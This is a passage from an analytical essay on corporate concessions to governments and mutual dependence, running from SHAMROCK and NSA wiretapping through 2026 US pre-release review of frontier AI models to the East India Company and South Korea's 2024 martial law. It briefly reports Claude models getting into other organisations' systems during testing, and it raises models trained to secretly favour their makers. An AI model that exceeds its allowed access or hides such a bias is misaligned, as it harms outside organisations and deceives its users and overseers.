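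The programme, called SHAMROCK, lasted almost 30 years. The companies wanted little or no money, but they wanted protection from prosecution and feared that their employees' union would find out. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the defence secretary, assured executives that they would be safe under the current administration, though he could not bind the next one. He asked congressional leaders in 1948 to change the law, but no bill passed. His successor repeated the assurance in 1949, and the committee found no sign that the companies asked again.

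The executives had believed that the government wanted foreign governments' telegrams. In the 1960s the NSA, which had taken over the work, began to receive magnetic tapes that its computers could search. The agency looked for the names of American protesters, among others, and by the early 1970s its analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. Officials didn't have to ask the companies for anything new, because the companies were still handing over everything. The defence secretary ended the programme in May 1975, as Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies. Nobody prosecuted the companies, so Forrestal's promise held in practice far longer than he had been able to guarantee.

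After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications and call records without court orders. AT&T and other phone companies helped, relying on written assurances that the president had approved the programme. Many executives wanted to prevent another attack, and the companies also had a commercial motive because the government was a large customer. In 2015 *The New York Times* and ProPublica published NSA documents in which the agency praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help".

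Qwest, a phone company in the western United States, refused. The lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said Nacchio declined because the government had no warrant and would not seek one. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading. He claimed that the NSA had already cut Qwest out of a contract in early 2001, after he turned down an earlier request, and that this explained why the company's results fell short of what he had expected. No court fully tested the claim. The prosecution had a strong case, because he had sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of shares while his staff were warning him about the company's targets. Qwest's loss of contracts would be punishment in the model's sense, but most of the evidence for it comes from Nacchio, who was trying to avoid prison.

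After newspapers revealed the programme, customers filed about 40 lawsuits against the companies that had cooperated. In July 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss such cases if the attorney general certified that a company had received a written assurance from the government. This was a much better deal than the telegraph companies got. A fair argument for the immunity is that a company shown an official letter after a terrorist attack can hardly check whether the president is right about the law. But the others could have asked for a warrant, as Qwest did. Companies could also learn from the immunity that Congress might rescue them if they helped illegally, but that they could expect nothing for refusing.

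### The "common prosperity" pledges

On 17 August 2021 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that called on wealthy people and businesses to give more back to society, as part of a campaign for "common prosperity". The next day Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan ($7.7 billion), having already pledged the same amount in April. On 2 September Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025, about two-thirds of its profit in the previous financial year. The meeting had set no amounts and named no companies. Neither company needed more detailed instructions, because Ant's share sale had collapsed the previous autumn and Alibaba had paid its record fine in April.

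Tencent's pledge did not exempt it from regulation. Twelve days later, regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week. They had stopped approving new games in July, and Tencent, the world's largest games company, did not receive another commercial licence until November 2022, about 18 months after its last. In January 2023 Alibaba accepted the state shareholding in its media subsidiary, and that July regulators fined Tencent's payment business 3 billion yuan and Ant 7.1 billion.

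The government did start to treat Alibaba and Tencent better. In August 2024 the market regulator announced that Alibaba had finished three years of corrections, and in February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma and Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, to a meeting with business leaders. The pledges may have helped a little, but the main cause was probably that China's economy had slowed and the government wanted private companies to invest, especially in AI. If so, the companies regained favour because the government needed them, and it could withdraw that favour when its needs changed.

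### Settlements and free software in Washington

During the 2024 campaign Trump wrote that Mark Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in the election. After Trump won, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. A reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, and Trump answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg said the old system had removed too much legitimate speech. He may well have meant it, since he had complained before the election about political pressure to remove content.

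Conviction is a less likely explanation for the legal settlements. Trump had sued Meta, Twitter and Google's YouTube for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022 because the First Amendment does not restrain private companies. Meta nevertheless agreed to pay $25 million in January 2025, X (formerly Twitter) paid about $10 million, and YouTube paid $24.5 million in September, most of it for a new White House ballroom. These sums were trivial for companies of their size, which fits the model, in which a cheap concession is worth making even when punishment is unlikely.

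Meta still had to stand trial in the antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission brought in 2020, during Trump's first term, to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg lobbied the White House to settle, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, but the trial began in April 2025. Meta won in November because Judge James Boasberg found that it no longer had a monopoly. At a hearing that began a week before the YouTube settlement, government lawyers also asked a judge to break up Google's advertising business. These cases are some evidence that prosecutors did not simply obey the president, and they suggest that the firms gained little from the settlements.

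Broadcasters had more varied results. ABC paid $15 million in December 2024 to end a libel suit by Trump, and nine months later Carr threatened the network over Jimmy Kimmel. Paramount paid $16 million in July 2025 over an edited interview on CBS. Three weeks later the FCC approved its merger with Skydance, after Skydance had promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Paramount denied that the payment and the approval were connected. The approval is the clearest success among these bargains, but to get it the new owners also gave up some say over how their news division handled complaints.

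In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered U.S. federal agencies a year of access to its models for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These may have been ordinary introductory offers, because an agency that gets used to a product may later pay full price. The discount gave Anthropic little protection, since Trump ordered every agency to stop using its models six months after the offer.

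### Review of new models before release

In early May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, although no law required them to (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign an order later that month that would have set up a wider system, and that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing. Trump cancelled the signing hours beforehand because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

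The cancelled draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), with a figure of 30 days.

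Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can attack computer systems. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not the public release, so the public could wait longer. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying new models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

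A developer can withhold its model from the government but cannot stop the NSA from classifying it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told companies in a post quoted by Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a bank or a cloud provider might hesitate to use a model that the NSA considered dangerous and whose developer had refused a review.

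The law firm Morrison Foerster advised in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that engaging early might help companies build credibility with security agencies and influence who becomes a trusted partner. A developer that helps choose the first users of its model could favour its own best customers.

#### The delay of GPT-5.6

The first large case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came before the new system was ready. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported on 25 June 2026 that two White House offices had asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. Thirteen days earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

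OpenAI's public explanation, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was that the limited release was the best route to a wide one within weeks. The company also said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept useful tools from customers, including people defending computer networks. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington while the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model. The restrictions ended on 7 July, and the public got GPT-5.6 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

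A White House official disputed that anyone had given OpenAI clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the order but fits less well with what happened. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model.

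The same source, however, said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the export order, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, so what happened to Anthropic does not fully explain why OpenAI gave in. OpenAI kept what it most wanted, a wide release about two weeks after the preview. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, during which most users had no access. On this narrow comparison, cooperation got OpenAI a milder restriction, although Anthropic had also been cooperating with officials in the months before its models went offline.

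Anthropic had withheld the first Mythos model from the public in April, though the government had not asked it to. It gave the model to selected organisations and then proposed adding about 70, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed the expansion, partly on security grounds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" and described its talks with the government as collaborative (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Breaking Defense counted about 150 organisations with a preview version by early June, so any delay was short.

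#### Danger or fear

The case for reviewing these models is strong because the newest ones can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software faster than anyone can repair them, and an early look gives hospitals, banks and utilities time to prepare. OpenAI's own tests support the concern. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI warned that its tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools. Models have also caused trouble without any malicious user. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during testing.

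Leicht accepts all of this but still thinks developers comply partly out of fear. In his account, the administration imposed the export controls on Fable 5 because it felt left out, and no sensible developer will now risk releasing a frontier model without asking first. He expects officials to apply pressure less openly once the NSA has four weeks with each model. They will not need to forbid a release, because they can delay it by testing slowly and waiting until after the weekend to return calls.

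Both accounts can be true, since a real danger is also the best reason an official could give for a delay that served some other purpose. But they predict different things. If the purpose is security, delays should be longest for the models best at hacking and should end when the tests do, whatever the developer's politics. The two-week delay for GPT-5.6 fits that well. If developers cooperate mainly out of fear, they will also begin to offer concessions unrelated to hacking, such as softer answers about politicians. No such concession has come to light, but it would be hard to detect. Nobody can know how voluntary the review is until a developer declines it and releases a powerful model anyway.

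#### The framework in the autumn of 2026

Officials finished the framework on 1 August and discussed it with companies a few days later, but the White House had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the companies that know its contents, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published, Stan reported. Some details of how the NSA tests for hacking skills should stay secret because they would help attackers, but that is no reason to hide the deadlines, the means of objecting to a label, or what happens to a company that declines.

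The public can also see less of the testing than before. Officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that the centre has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, and that some officials wanted to move the testing to the NSA. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November carried by PBS News, cited unnamed sources in reporting that staff at the centre, by then renamed, were reporting informally to a White House office after recently being asked to. If political staff can influence the tests, a developer has to worry about pleasing them as well as passing the tests.

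On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate two-page accord. They agreed that developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors and report to a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties, so the public has nothing to enforce if a company stops. The companies gave up little, since most of them already did some of these things, and they avoided a law.

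### Did early cooperation preserve independence?

A company is independent if it can refuse the next demand, which is not the same as staying in business.

| Firm | Its business afterwards | Later demands | What limited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| German donors, 1933 | Grew with rearmament | An annual levy and more state control | Military defeat |
| Associated Press, 1935 | Stayed in Berlin until 1941 | Tighter control of photographs | War between the two countries |
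| IBM's German subsidiary | IBM recovered it after 1945 | Attempts to end American control | Military defeat |
| Telegraph companies, 1945 | Unharmed | Spread to Americans' messages | Congressional investigation |
| Phone companies, 2001 | Unharmed, with immunity | Continued for years under court orders | Leaks, courts and a 2015 law |
| Tencent and Alibaba, 2021 | Survived, with heavy costs | Fines, limits on games, state shares | The government's own change of policy |
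| Meta, 2025 | Unharmed | The monopoly trial went ahead | A court |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Released its model two weeks later | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

Nearly all these firms kept their business, but it is much harder to find one whose cooperation left it better able to refuse later demands. In the model, a concession should make a harsher demand less likely, yet in most of these cases the demands continued or grew. When they stopped, it was usually because someone other than the firm had stopped them. For example, Judge Boasberg would presumably have reached the same conclusion about Meta's monopoly if the company had never paid Trump anything.

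Firms that refused also lost business. Keystone and Wide World lost their German businesses, and Anthropic lost most of its government work. But Qwest's customers had no reason to sue it over the NSA programme, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. Those firms could refuse because they could operate without what the government controlled. AP could not have stayed in Berlin on its own terms, and Alibaba could not have moved its customers out of China, so they had to give way or leave.

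The list is also biased towards concessions that led to something worse, since the others leave fewer records. Refusing might have hurt some firms far more, as it hurt Junkers. The cases therefore cannot show that early cooperation usually fails, but they do show that the firms rarely got anything they could enforce. Forrestal could not promise what the next president would do, and Chinese regulators promised Tencent nothing. The phone companies are the exception, because Congress wrote their protection into law, though only after they had taken the risk.

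## How governments come to depend on firms

In most of the cases so far, the company had more to lose than the government. Sometimes the government has more to lose, and officials hesitate to inspect a company, fine it or buy from its rivals. The company may be costly to replace, or able to switch off something the state relies on. It may know things that officials don't, or pay for election campaigns. It may also be so large that its collapse would damage the whole economy.

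### Suppliers that are costly to replace

Suppose a ministry rents its computing from one company. A rival would charge 90 million a year, but moving the ministry's records would cost another 60 million. Over a three-year contract, switching would cost 330 million, or 110 million a year, so the current supplier can charge almost 110 million a year and still be cheaper. If moving the records cost only 15 million, the limit would be 95 million. The company could also charge just 90 million and expect the ministry to drop an investigation in return.

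These invented figures leave out time, which can matter more than price. NASA, the American space agency, hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, partly to avoid relying on one company. Ten years later, NASA still did not have a second working spacecraft. Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, and the two astronauts aboard came home in a SpaceX Dragon the following March.

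In June 2025 President Trump fell out with Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft taking crews to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cancel. Musk could not easily have carried out his threat either, because the government was one of SpaceX's largest customers and also licensed its launches.

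### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the Russian invasion of February 2022. SpaceX switched the service on within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. In early 2025 Starlink had more than 7,000 satellites, while OneWeb, the nearest alternative, had about 650. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off.

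People disagree about what happened in September 2022, when Ukraine sent naval drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that SpaceX had deactivated nothing because the service had never been active there. He said Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend it, and he had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage.

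The correction matters because refusing a new service is less serious than cutting off an attack under way. But even by Musk's account, a company owner decided whether an army his own government supported could carry out an operation. Musk also said that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without official approval and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it. If so, the US government could have overruled him, though there is no public evidence that anyone asked the president to.

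Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Three people told the agency that Musk had ordered coverage cut in areas including parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022, and that troops suddenly lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service in 2023, which gave SpaceX a customer it had good reason not to offend. The contract's terms were mostly secret, so Ukrainians could not check who now decided where the service worked. The contract also left them more exposed to Washington. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied the report. SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company blocked unregistered terminals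 at Ukraine's request, and Russian troops who had been using smuggled ones lost their connections.

### Microsoft, the Israeli army and the International Criminal Court

A supplier that can switch off its product can refuse to take part in repression. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it ordered a second review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said its terms of service forbade the mass surveillance of civilians.

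Microsoft left its other work for Israel in place, including cybersecurity. It acted only after journalists had published the story and its employees had protested for months, some of whom it dismissed. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft could not end the surveillance by withdrawing its services while another supplier was available.

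A government can also limit this power by contract. *The Guardian* and its partners reported in October 2025 that Israel's cloud agreement with Google and Amazon barred both companies from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use broke their usual terms. For the buyer, such terms are a prudent protection against a supplier sabotaging its army, and the Pentagon gave a similar fear, that a supplier might alter its model, as a reason for excluding Anthropic. But the terms also prevent a company from refusing to help watch a civilian population.

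The International Criminal Court in The Hague depended on Microsoft for email. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that serve a person under such sanctions risk heavy fines, and their managers risk prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had switched to a Swiss provider.

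Microsoft denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected after a process in which it stayed in contact with the court, but did not make clear who had disconnected him. The answer affects how much blame Microsoft deserves, but it matters less to other foreign customers, because the sanctions would have put any American provider in the same position.

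A foreign government that uses an American cloud depends on both the company and the US government. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if anyone ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise offers some protection, but a customer could still lose its email while the case was under way, and Microsoft could lose the case. In October, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. Anthropic's foreign customers had less warning in June 2026, when a US export order took the company's newest models offline.

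### Knowledge that only the company has

Officials who regulate AI often have to ask developers how their products work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. A company can exploit its greater knowledge without lying, for example by proposing a safety test that its own model already passes and its rivals' models fail. In principle, it could also train a model to secretly favour the company, and a ministry using the model might never find out.

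Governments sometimes bring the companies directly into policymaking. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), by the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, describes a national commission on AI and security that the United States formed in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It recommended that the state pay for much more AI research and that companies and universities carry out most of it. Congress could hardly have got good advice without people who had built such systems, but their companies stood to receive some of the money.

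Common Wealth also sees the industry's influence in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, because the order mostly regulated harmful uses and did not make companies disclose their training data. Microsoft's chief executive had publicly favoured regulating applications. But the order's rule on sharing safety test results conflicts with the claim that companies got what they wanted.

Having more than one source of information limits this kind of dependence. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license several private regulators and let AI companies choose among them, which would give officials several sources of data and expertise. The paper concedes that these regulators would sell their services to the companies they check and might help those companies cheat.

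#### A count of capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map the ways AI companies influence the rules that govern them. They listed 27 "mechanisms" in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Members of their own circle had collected 25. The researchers sampled the other 75 from 181 relevant Reuters articles, which they had narrowed down from 24,629 search results. The Reuters articles dated from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

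Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This left 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common groups of mechanisms were influence over public debate and evasion of the law. The researchers also found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States. About half the articles contained an argument that justified the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

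The list is useful as a guide to what to look for, but the count is weak evidence of how common capture is. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the hand-collected articles and only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, so the results depended heavily on the choice of articles. The low initial agreement suggests that the categories were hard to apply. They are also very broad. They include exaggerating what a technology can do and breaking copyright law, and a company can do both without any public body serving it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge possible sampling bias, their reliance on one news agency, and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Even so, they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports.

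### Money in elections and lobbying

Companies can also try to choose the politicians who will regulate them. In the United States they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

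The money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

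Leading the Future won all three of its first Republican primaries in March, in districts that the party was almost certain to hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

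After that the networks became more cautious. Less than a week before the November election, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Stan also cites a count by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in a wider group that included cryptocurrency super PACs. The candidates they backed won safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

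The results don't show that the money hurt these candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) notes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so many of the Republicans might have lost anyway. Counting seats also leaves out the other reasons for spending. A new member in a safe seat may feel grateful for an early donation, and one who supports regulation may do so less openly after seeing $8 million spent against Bores. Nobody has measured either effect. But the election showed that money is a poor way to win support for something voters dislike. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

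Lobbying attracts less attention from voters, which may make it more effective. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, calculated in 2025 that technology companies were spending €151 million a year to lobby the European Union. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, as many companies had asked. The Commission said the technical standards were not ready, and there is no good way to tell how much this and the lobbying each contributed to its decision.

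### Too important to fail: the East India Company

A government that can't let a company fail will share its losses, so the company can take bigger risks. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips, but she soon took it back. David Sacks replied for the administration that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five leading developers and if one failed, others would take its place. That is a good argument about a single failure, but it is weaker if they all get into trouble together because they rely on the same investors and the same boom.

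The British Parliament faced this problem in 1773 with the English East India Company. The Company dealt with the British state for more than 250 years, and the balance of power between them changed more than once. However, it traded in goods rather than information, and Ehrlich, in *The East India Company and the Politics of Knowledge*, warns that popular histories risk exaggerating its likeness to modern corporations.

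For its first century the Company was the weaker party. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, which the monarch could cancel with two years' notice. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2016) describes how later kings licensed the Company's rivals and demanded loans from it. In 1641 Charles I took the Company's pepper, worth £63,283, and never fully paid for it. In 1697, when William III needed money for a war with France, the Company offered to lend £500,000. A rival group offered £2 million and won the trading rights, although the two companies later merged. The state had this power because it could sell the monopoly to someone else.

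The Company became much harder to replace after its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757. By 1765 it controlled the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest regions of India. The government required it to pay £400,000 a year and relied on it to help defend British India against the French. According to World History Encyclopedia, 23 per cent of MPs in the 1770s worked for the Company or owned its shares. When Parliament considered whether Bengal's taxes belonged to the Company or the Crown, MPs upheld the Company's claim. Open's *The First Predator* reports that nearly a quarter of the MPs who voted for the claim held Company stock.

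By 1772 the Company was running out of money, mainly because of its wars in India but partly because of the payments to the government. The following year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and gave it privileges in the American tea trade that provoked the Boston Tea Party. In return, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the Company had to recognise the state's ultimate authority over its Indian territory. A new governor-general and council, some of whom the government chose, took charge there.

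The Company repaid the loan by 1777 but still resisted the government's demands. When its charter came up for renewal, the prime minister, Lord North, asked it for a £2 million loan and threatened to end its monopoly. In 1781 he settled for a payment of £400,000, which it never made in full. Bogart attributes this to the French threat to India and the Company's strength in Parliament. In 1783 the Company and the king defeated a bill to put the Company under closer government control, which helped to bring down the government. The next prime minister, William Pitt, got a milder law passed in 1784. It created a Board of Control, made up of six government appointees who could direct the Company's policies.

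The balance changed again partly because taxes grew, so the government needed the Company's money less. According to Bogart's figures, customs duties on the Company's non-tea goods, which came mostly from India, fell from 4 per cent of government revenue in 1790 to 0.2 per cent in 1810. Manufacturers in Manchester and Liverpool had also become richer and wanted to trade with India themselves, and towns sent Parliament 130 petitions. The charter was due for renewal in 1813, so the government could decline to renew the parts it no longer wanted.

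Chance also helped end the Company's monopoly on trade with India. In May 1812 a gunman killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, whose government had the support of 57 per cent of the Company's MPs. After the election that followed, only 28 per cent sided with the new government. In 1813 the Company lost its India monopoly but kept the one on trade with China, which supplied tea whose duties still brought in 4.5 per cent of government revenue. The assassination and the new belief in free trade should each have threatened both monopolies, so the survival of the China monopoly suggests that the state's need for money mattered more.

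Each new charter reduced the East India Company's independence. It lost its monopoly on trade with China in 1833, and the Board of Control gained full authority over it, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. After Indians revolted against the Company's rule in 1857, Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown. By then the government had directed the Company's policies for more than 70 years, so it had people who knew how to run what it was taking over. A state that tried to seize a leading AI developer today would have far fewer people who knew how to run it.

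### When each needs the other

The American government and its AI companies now depend on each other, in a relationship Leicht calls "co-dependent". The government needs the leading developers to stay in business, or it will lose its strategic advantage and a stock market boom. The developers will accept a great deal of government control to keep competing. The government can delay their models, and it influences how quickly they get power, chips and building permits. The AI Now Institute says the industry could not grow without government support, including procurement and land deals that favour a few large companies.

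The state helped create this dependence. Common Wealth notes that in the mid-1960s the US government paid for two-thirds of the research done by electrical equipment companies, which then included IBM and AT&T. The government could also act against companies it had supported. IBM began selling its software separately from its computers in 1970 partly to avoid an antitrust case. Common Wealth calls today's government and technology companies "frenemies" because they sometimes strengthen each other and sometimes take power from each other.

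This dependence can restrain both sides, but only when they need each other about equally. A government has a reason not to ruin a developer whose next model it wants, and a developer has a reason not to defy a government when it needs a grid connection. The quarrel between Trump and Musk fits this pattern, because each could badly hurt the other and neither carried out his threat. The Defense Department, however, had other suppliers in February 2026, so its use of Claude did little to protect Anthropic.

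Mutual dependence also doesn't give governments or firms a reason to protect anyone else. In 2025 the Trump administration and many AI companies wanted to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws. They argued, reasonably, that complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small companies. But Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state laws, so residents would have lost protections without getting others in return. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such state laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

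The companies and the government tend to restrain each other when one would bear the burden of the other's demand, and to cooperate when someone else would. Common Wealth goes further and describes them as a single ruling coalition, but that is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic lawsuits, the antitrust cases or two networks of AI donors spending millions against each other.

Outsiders can still break up such a bargain if they have some power, as the senators and the voters who opposed data centres did. In 1813 the manufacturers of Manchester and Liverpool could petition Parliament against the East India Company's monopoly, and the government needed their support. The people of Bengal had suffered far more under the arrangement. The Company's officials had kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1769–70, which probably killed millions. But Bengalis had no vote in Britain, even after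 the Crown took over the Company's rule in 1858.

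## What advanced AI changes

People with no other power over a government can still refuse to work for it. Bengalis had no vote under the East India Company, but the Company could not rule them without Indian soldiers, and the revolt of 1857 began among those soldiers. Advanced AI may weaken this check by doing the work instead. If so, rulers will have more reason to control AI companies than they had to control telegraph or phone companies.

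A ruler who controls one of the companies making the best AI models may need very few other people if four premises hold: rulers have depended on people who can refuse; AI can do the work of officials, analysts and soldiers; AI follows the instructions and training of whoever controls it; and only a few companies make the best models. There is a lot of historical evidence for the first premise, but the others are partly forecasts.

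### South Korea in December 2024

At 22.27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to demand an end to it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names some of the officers who obstructed him. The special forces' helicopters needed permission to fly over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, starting at 22.46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23.40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops to wait on the far side of the river. At 01.02 the lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law.

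Other officials refused or stalled. The deputy head of the intelligence service did not act on Yoon's telephoned order to help arrest politicians. A brigade commander at the Assembly kept the live ammunition himself, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). All seven lawyers at the military counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers sent to the commission passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store and removed no servers. But they photographed the computer system and took the duty officers' phones.

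Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the plot would probably have succeeded without the field commanders' decisions. That is plausible but hard to prove. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance as well as to the passive conduct of soldiers and police (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*). Citizens and lawmakers had barricaded the entrances, and the plan was also poor. Even so, a delay of 40 minutes mattered a lot because some lawmakers were still climbing fences to get in.

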